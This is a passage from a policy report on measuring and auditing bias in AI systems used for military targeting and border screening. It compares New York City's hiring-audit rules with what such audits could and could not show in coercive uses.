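The estimates in the third row are higher because they leave out rounds in which the advice was right, and they adjust for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The last row probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had no need to change their answer.

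This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply obey a machine. It does not establish that training made the difference, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and were tested three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Trained users might therefore be especially vulnerable to a manufacturer's false assurances.

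The experiment was about aircraft rather than ethnic groups or sexes, so it cannot show whether people check a machine's advice less carefully when it concerns a group they distrust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to a system more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This suggests that deference could become unfair even without prejudice, because users may stop checking software that is nearly always right about most people and so miss its errors about a small minority.

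An officer reviewing a name on a target list also has a harder task than a cadet comparing an aircraft's wings with a guide, because the officer may have no picture that shows whether the name belongs there and may have orders to accept the list. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. If so, training the officers better would not have solved the problem, because they were applying their commanders' rules.

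### Equal error rates and lethal force

Equal error rates across groups would not reassure some critics of military AI. Suppose a system wrongly marks 10 of 10,000 civilians in group A as fighters and 30 of 10,000 in group B. Engineers could close the gap by making the system worse for group A, so that it wrongly marks 30 there too. The system would then pass a test of equal false positive rates, but 20 more civilians would be in danger. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is hard to think of a use where it would be less acceptable than targeting.

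A fairness test can avoid this by forbidding any change that makes a group worse off. But equal error rates could still be far too high. An army may also knowingly accept many civilian deaths even when it has identified the target correctly, as the reported rules for using Lavender show. Comparing error rates between groups does not address whether such an attack should happen.

Talk of fairness may also make a weapon seem acceptable. If a government announces that it has removed racial bias from its targeting software, the public may conclude that the software is safe or its use justified. Acheson asks why armies should use AI at all, given that its benefits are so far only asserted. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and gives this as a key reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

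That last argument needs a further reason to treat machines differently from soldiers, whose bias cannot be eliminated either. The reason might be the scale at which machines operate, or the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Someone who holds that view would oppose even a perfectly fair weapon, so they do not need evidence about bias.

Fairness tests have led authorities to stop some coercive uses of AI, although it is reasonable to worry that such tests lend a system respectability. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after a pilot failed to show that it was fair, and Essex Police suspended live face recognition after a test found a disparity. Both had agreed to tests that could embarrass them. A secret test by an army would not put the same pressure on it to stop.

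### Group error rates and the duty to take precautions

Separate error rates for each group are useful even to those who reject equality as the standard. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI notes that no rule of this law mentions bias, but that negligently failing to take reasonable steps can breach the duty of precaution even if nobody intended the harm.

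Suppose a commander learns that a detector overlooks 5 percent of civilians overall but 40 percent of those in wheelchairs. Near a rehabilitation clinic, the 40 percent rate is a good reason to send a drone for another look or have a person study the video, though the overall rate alone would give little reason to hesitate. The commander doesn't need to make the two rates equal. Doing so by overlooking more of the other civilians would not be justified, because it would put them in avoidable danger.

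The law may also forbid unequal treatment as such. Bode and Bhila cite the prohibition on *adverse distinction*, which bars discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria in applying the law of war. SIPRI is more cautious. The rule clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it covers the choice of targets. (Border screening in peacetime falls under human rights and discrimination law instead.)

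Much of the legal argument about precautions depends on what an attacker could reasonably have foreseen. The civilian record may therefore matter, even though it cannot provide a military error rate. After the hospital algorithm and the face recognition tests, an army can hardly claim it did not know that software might work worse for some groups, which is a reason to require it to check. The record is a weaker basis for saying that a commander should have foreseen a particular error, such as a failure to recognise a local gesture of surrender, unless someone had tested for it or warned about it.

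## Why an audit built for hiring or credit may not transfer

If the civilian record is a reason to require armies and border agencies to check their software for bias, they need a method. Employers in New York City already have one, with rules about which data to use, which groups to compare and what to publish. An agency could copy it, but most of its steps rely on facts about hiring that don't hold at a border or in a war.

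### A hiring audit, step by step

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. For each group, the auditor finds the selection rate, which is the share of applicants who move forward, and then computes

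impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity. If the software gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) is a recent example. The accountancy firm had not yet used its new tool, so it supplied 95,715 applications from June 2025 to April 2026, with a record of whether each one had "passed". (The summary does not make clear whether the new tool or the firm's earlier process produced these outcomes.) The main results were:

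| | Applications | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53,448 | 41,972 | 78.5% | 1.00 |
| Women | 33,578 | 25,627 | 76.3% | 0.97 |
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 3,410 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
| White | 24,464 | 21,081 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 6,550 | 5,450 | 83.2% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 6,674 | 5,357 | 80.3% | 0.93 |
| Asian | 41,715 | 29,312 | 70.3% | 0.81 |

Readers usually judge such ratios by the *four-fifths rule* in US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. PwC's lowest ratio is just above four-fifths, and about 540 more rejections among the 41,715 Asian applications would have put it below. The disparity looks larger in rejection rates, since Asian applications failed more than twice as often as white ones (29.7 against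 13.8 percent).

The audit can't show whether that difference was unfair, because it has no data on who was qualified, and Asian applicants may have applied for different jobs. Under American employment law, a low ratio is only the first step in a case, as Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. The employer can then argue that its test was job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Selbst and colleagues write that it is incorrect to treat the 80 percent line alone as the legal test.

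Local Law 144 doesn't include these later steps, and it sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the hypothetical employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, although it could still face a lawsuit under other laws.

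### Running it on a border risk score

Suppose a border agency hires the same auditor to test a score used to select travellers for a search. The auditor must first sort the travellers into groups. Passports record sex and nationality, but the agency may not have data on race, religion or disability.

Missing records are a problem even in hiring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits made under the New York law and found that 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with a missing record belonged to a single group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate must lie between

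s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

On this assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that disclosed how many records were missing. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The range can be enormous. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers software from the company Eightfold that scores how well candidates match a job. It reports gender for 21.5 million applications and lists 53.2 million more without one. Of the known applications, 62.4 percent of women's and 59.9 percent of men's scored above the median. The formula allows an impact ratio for men of anything from 0.18 to 1.48. (The summary gives it as 0.932, but dividing the two published rates gives 0.96.)

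The missing applications may also differ from the known ones. At most half of the scores in a dataset can be above its median, yet 61 percent of the applications with a known gender scored above it. Unless Eightfold counted scores equal to the median, or computed the median some other way, a smaller share of the applications with no known gender must have scored above it. At a border where nobody records race, *a* and *s* are both zero, and the formula allows any rate from 0 to 100 percent.

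The agency could ask travellers to state their race in a voluntary survey, or infer it from names and photographs, which BABL AI's criteria allow if the company justifies the method. Either method would add errors, and travellers might reasonably hesitate to give a border agency more personal data, even to show that it treats them fairly.

The auditor must next decide what counts as selection. Nearly every job applicant wants to advance, but travellers want to avoid being flagged, while the agency wants the software to flag smugglers. If being let through counts as selection, the four-fifths rule becomes almost impossible to break. Any system that flags fewer than one in five people in every group lets more than 80 percent of each group through, so the ratio between any two groups' rates is above 0.8. The system would satisfy the rule even if it flagged 19 percent of one group and nobody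 else.

If being flagged counts as selection instead, flag rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 give a ratio of 0.5. That looks like a serious violation, but it could easily be chance in a sample of 10,000 travellers per group. The four-fifths rule is tolerable as a rough guide when a sizeable share of applicants succeed, as at PwC, but it has little meaning when an outcome is very rare or nearly universal.

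Even a sensible ratio would not measure errors. The imaginary border agency from the start of this report let through 76 percent of group A and 74.4 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.98, though it flagged honest travellers in group B twice as often as those in group A. To find that disparity, an auditor must know who was honest, and selective labels hide this for most of the people officers never searched. Records of past suspicion are a poor substitute because they also reflect how police treat different groups, as *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) points out about arrest data.

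New York's rules let an employer that has never used a hiring tool rely on an audit of other employers' applicants. The medical experiments make it doubtful that audit results transfer this way. If a gap between age groups can reverse between two wards of one hospital, an audit at an airport in one country is a weak basis for approving the same score at another country's land border.

An annual audit can also go out of date before the next one is due. Smugglers who learn that officers seldom search families may start travelling as families within weeks. Publishing flag rates by group could help them do this, so the agency has a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, which an employer usually lacks. New York's law lets employers withhold information about their data where disclosure would interfere with a law enforcement investigation. The agency could still show the full results to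 an independent inspector and publish less detail.

### Running it on target recognition

A target detector has no applicant records, so the auditor must first establish who was there to be detected. This is feasible in a staged trial but often not after a real strike.

Whether detection helps or harms a person depends on how it is used. The pedestrian detectors described earlier found 56.1 percent of children and 76.2 percent of adults. If an army used them to count bystanders, detection would protect people, and the impact ratio for children would be 0.74, below four-fifths. If a weapon attacked whatever it detected, being overlooked would be the good outcome, and adults would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.54. The software and its error rates are the same in both cases, so a single audit certificate could not cover both uses.

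The four-fifths tolerance is also far too loose for decisions about life and death. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 percent of surrendering soldiers in one group and 77 percent in another, because their gestures differ. The ratio is 0.81, so the weapon would pass. Yet it would fail to recognise 23 of every 100 surrendering soldiers in the second group, compared with 5 of every 100 in the first.

The groups compared in a hiring audit may also differ from those that matter in coercive uses. New York requires figures for sex and for race or ethnicity, and BABL AI lists age, disability, religion, national origin and citizenship among the characteristics it did not examine. "Asian" is a single category, so a Chinese and a Pakistani traveller would be in the same group. SIPRI names gender, ethnicity, age, culture, social class and disability as the main concerns in military systems, and also lists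 language as a concern.

Some of the distinctions that matter most in war are not demographic. A soldier who has just been wounded, or has dropped his rifle, gains legal protection within seconds. An auditor cannot look up that change in a personnel file, as they could sex or ethnicity, so the test images have to show people who are wounded or have dropped their weapons.

New York also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids misleading ratios from tiny samples. The city's worked example has only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But a military auditor who used the exemption could leave out wheelchair users because they are rare in the footage. That rarity is the reason to expect the software to miss them, so the better remedy is to film more of them.

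### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term *portability trap* for the mistake of carrying a fairness method from one social setting to another as if nothing had changed. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and in machine learning they sort problems by mathematical form, which encourages reuse. Predicting whether a borrower will default and whether a defendant will reoffend are both yes/no classifications, so the same software, and the same definition of fairness, can seem to suit both.

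An audit built for hiring may not transfer because the error that matters most can differ between settings. If hiring software wrongly advances a weak applicant, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects a good one, the applicant has no further chance. A fair hiring tool might therefore need to equalise the rate of wrongful rejections across groups above all. In a criminal court, wrongful findings of danger may matter most, because they keep people in jail. The four-fifths rule measures neither kind of error. When researchers turned it into a general formula for bias, they also left out the arguments about business necessity and alternatives that gave it its legal meaning.

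Whether an audit's findings hold also depends on how people use the software. Suppose a vendor guarantees that a risk score will not produce a racial disparity above a stated size. The guarantee may no longer hold if judges follow the score only some of the time, and it may be meaningless if they overrule the score more readily for one group. Officers who use a border score or a target list could invalidate an audit's findings in the same way.

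Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often methods fail when moved to a new setting. If fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules, failures found in a hiring department transfer no better than remedies developed there. The argument therefore applies to a critic who cites a hiring scandal as proof of what an army's software does, as well as to a vendor who offers the army a hiring certificate.

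Selbst and colleagues probably overstate the difficulty for narrow tasks such as matching two photographs. A tester can reuse the measurement for those tasks, but not the judgement about how many errors are acceptable.

### What an auditor can keep

The most useful part of New York's approach to keep is the requirement for separate figures for each group and each combination of groups. In the British police database test, a single figure for Black people would have hidden the much higher false positive rate for Black women. For coercive uses, these figures should be error rates, not selection rates, wherever testers can determine the correct answers.

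New York also requires data from real use unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. In that case an employer may use test data but must explain where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues show the risk of relying on test data. One audit they found used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. The equivalent of real data for a border agency is field-quality images, such as webcam pictures of tired travellers, and for an army it is footage from the drone, height and season in question.

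No set of images covers every condition, so auditors can add a stress test, such as the search for the largest nearby gap that Ehyaei and colleagues proposed. Their measure of how far people's features would have to move between two populations is called *Wasserstein distance*, or W. If P is the tested population and δ is the allowed distance, the audit computes

worst gap = the largest |gap(Q)| over all populations Q with W(P, Q) ≤ δ

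In a simplified case, a face-matching system gives each traveller one score and raises an alarm at 80 or above. Among 1,000 honest travellers from each group, it flags 20 in group A and 40 in group B, a gap of 2 percentage points. The tester believes that poor light could move any score by up to 3 points. Another 30 people in group B scored between 77 and 80, and ten of the 20 flagged in group A scored below 83. If poor light moved all 30 above the threshold and all ten below it, the system would flag 70 people in group B and ten in group A, a gap of 6 percentage points.

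The general method limits the average movement instead of each person's, so a few people can move a long way if most stay where they are. Checking every possible population would take too long, so the paper sets a penalty for movement and, for each person, weighs a move's effect on the gap against its penalty. The computer then searches for the penalty that gives the tightest limit, which is a much smaller problem.

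Ehyaei and colleagues show that the distance budget is shared among the combinations of group and true label in proportion to their size. In the simplest version, a combination that makes up 1 percent of the data can move up to 100 times as far, on average, as the limit for the whole population. A modest overall limit therefore allows drastic changes for a small minority. This is realistic, since new conditions might affect only wheelchair users, but it can make the guarantee for them too loose to be useful.

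The method requires trusted records of each person's group and true label, so it cannot be used on most risk scores and target lists. Someone also has to choose δ, which represents how much the new setting differs from the old one. The paper shows how to allow for sampling error, but not how an army could predict how different the next war will be. For a camera, testers could film the same volunteers in good and bad light and measure how much their scores change. Selbst and colleagues' argument also implies that treating a new setting as a shift in the data leaves out changes in what a flag means and what officers do with it.

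Records of errors in real use can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but they depend on people being able to challenge decisions. Jha notes that a young asylum seeker whom British officers judge to be an adult has no right of appeal and can contest the decision only through judicial review, a court procedure. Even so, three charities counted more than 1,300 children whom officials wrongly judged to be adults between January 2022 and June 2023. Victims of a mistaken air strike can rarely report it, so a military would have to look for its own errors.

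Auditors also need to identify what they tested. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. Without a version number, the researchers could not tell whether a change in results came from new software or new applicants. Police and armies should record the version, threshold and dates for the same reason.

Access for outsiders matters as much as the method. The British police database test found bias, but the public learned of it more than a year after police chiefs did.

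### Who has to test

New York employers have a clear duty to audit, but it has proved easy to avoid. The law applies to software that will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule narrows this to cases where an employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this definition, and even PwC reserves the right to say that its tool does not.

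Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 and knew of no enforcement action. Fines under New York City's AI hiring law start at no more than $500, though each day of use counts as a separate violation. A critical audit of the law has since increased the risk for employers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

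British age-estimation software raises a similar problem because, according to Jha, its "assistive" label keeps it outside most rules for high-risk AI. The first decision about age determines which asylum procedure a young person enters, usually before they have seen a lawyer. New York's definition might also exclude the software if officers treated its estimate as one factor among several. A better rule would depend on how often the estimate changes officers' decisions, which a trial can measure, rather than on how a ministry describes the tool.

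SIPRI argues that the duty to take precautions in war extends to how a system is designed, such as choosing representative training data. States have not agreed on how much testing this requires. The American promise to minimise unintended bias sets no error rate that a weapon must meet.

Diplomacy has moved slowly. SIPRI has contrasted the military talks with civilian rule-making such as the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and observed that the outcome documents of the UN weapons talks did not reflect states' concerns about bias. The December 2025 draft, described earlier, did address bias. Ireland had asked for future rules to include positive obligations on bias.

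SIPRI's most concrete testing proposal is for *weapons reviews*, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Reviewers could test whether outputs differ between demographic groups and whether the training data match the place where the army intends to fight. Users should also know what the data contained, how people labelled them and how the system performed in tests. An army could do all of this without publishing anything, so outsiders would still have to trust its account.

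For its data to represent local minorities, dialects and family structures, an army has to collect information about them, and some experts told SIPRI that this brings surveillance with it. A community might be misidentified less often but watched more. Private companies also build many of the underlying models without knowing where an army will use them, so they cannot collect the right local data in advance.

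Other proposals limit how armies use a system, whatever its test results. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons store. This would rule out attacks on people, for which group error rates are hardest to obtain. For decision-support systems, SIPRI wants staff to have several layers of checks against other sources and enough time to carry them out. A limit on use is easier to verify than a claim that software is unbiased, since an outsider may be able to establish that a weapon struck a town without access to the weapon's code.

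SIPRI also recommends training staff to recognise bias, and involving cultural and gender advisers and more diverse teams in development. An adviser who knows how people in a region surrender could prevent an error that a general audit would miss. Training may help less when an officer has only seconds to decide, and SIPRI leaves open whether users can reasonably be expected to spot bias in fast-moving operations.
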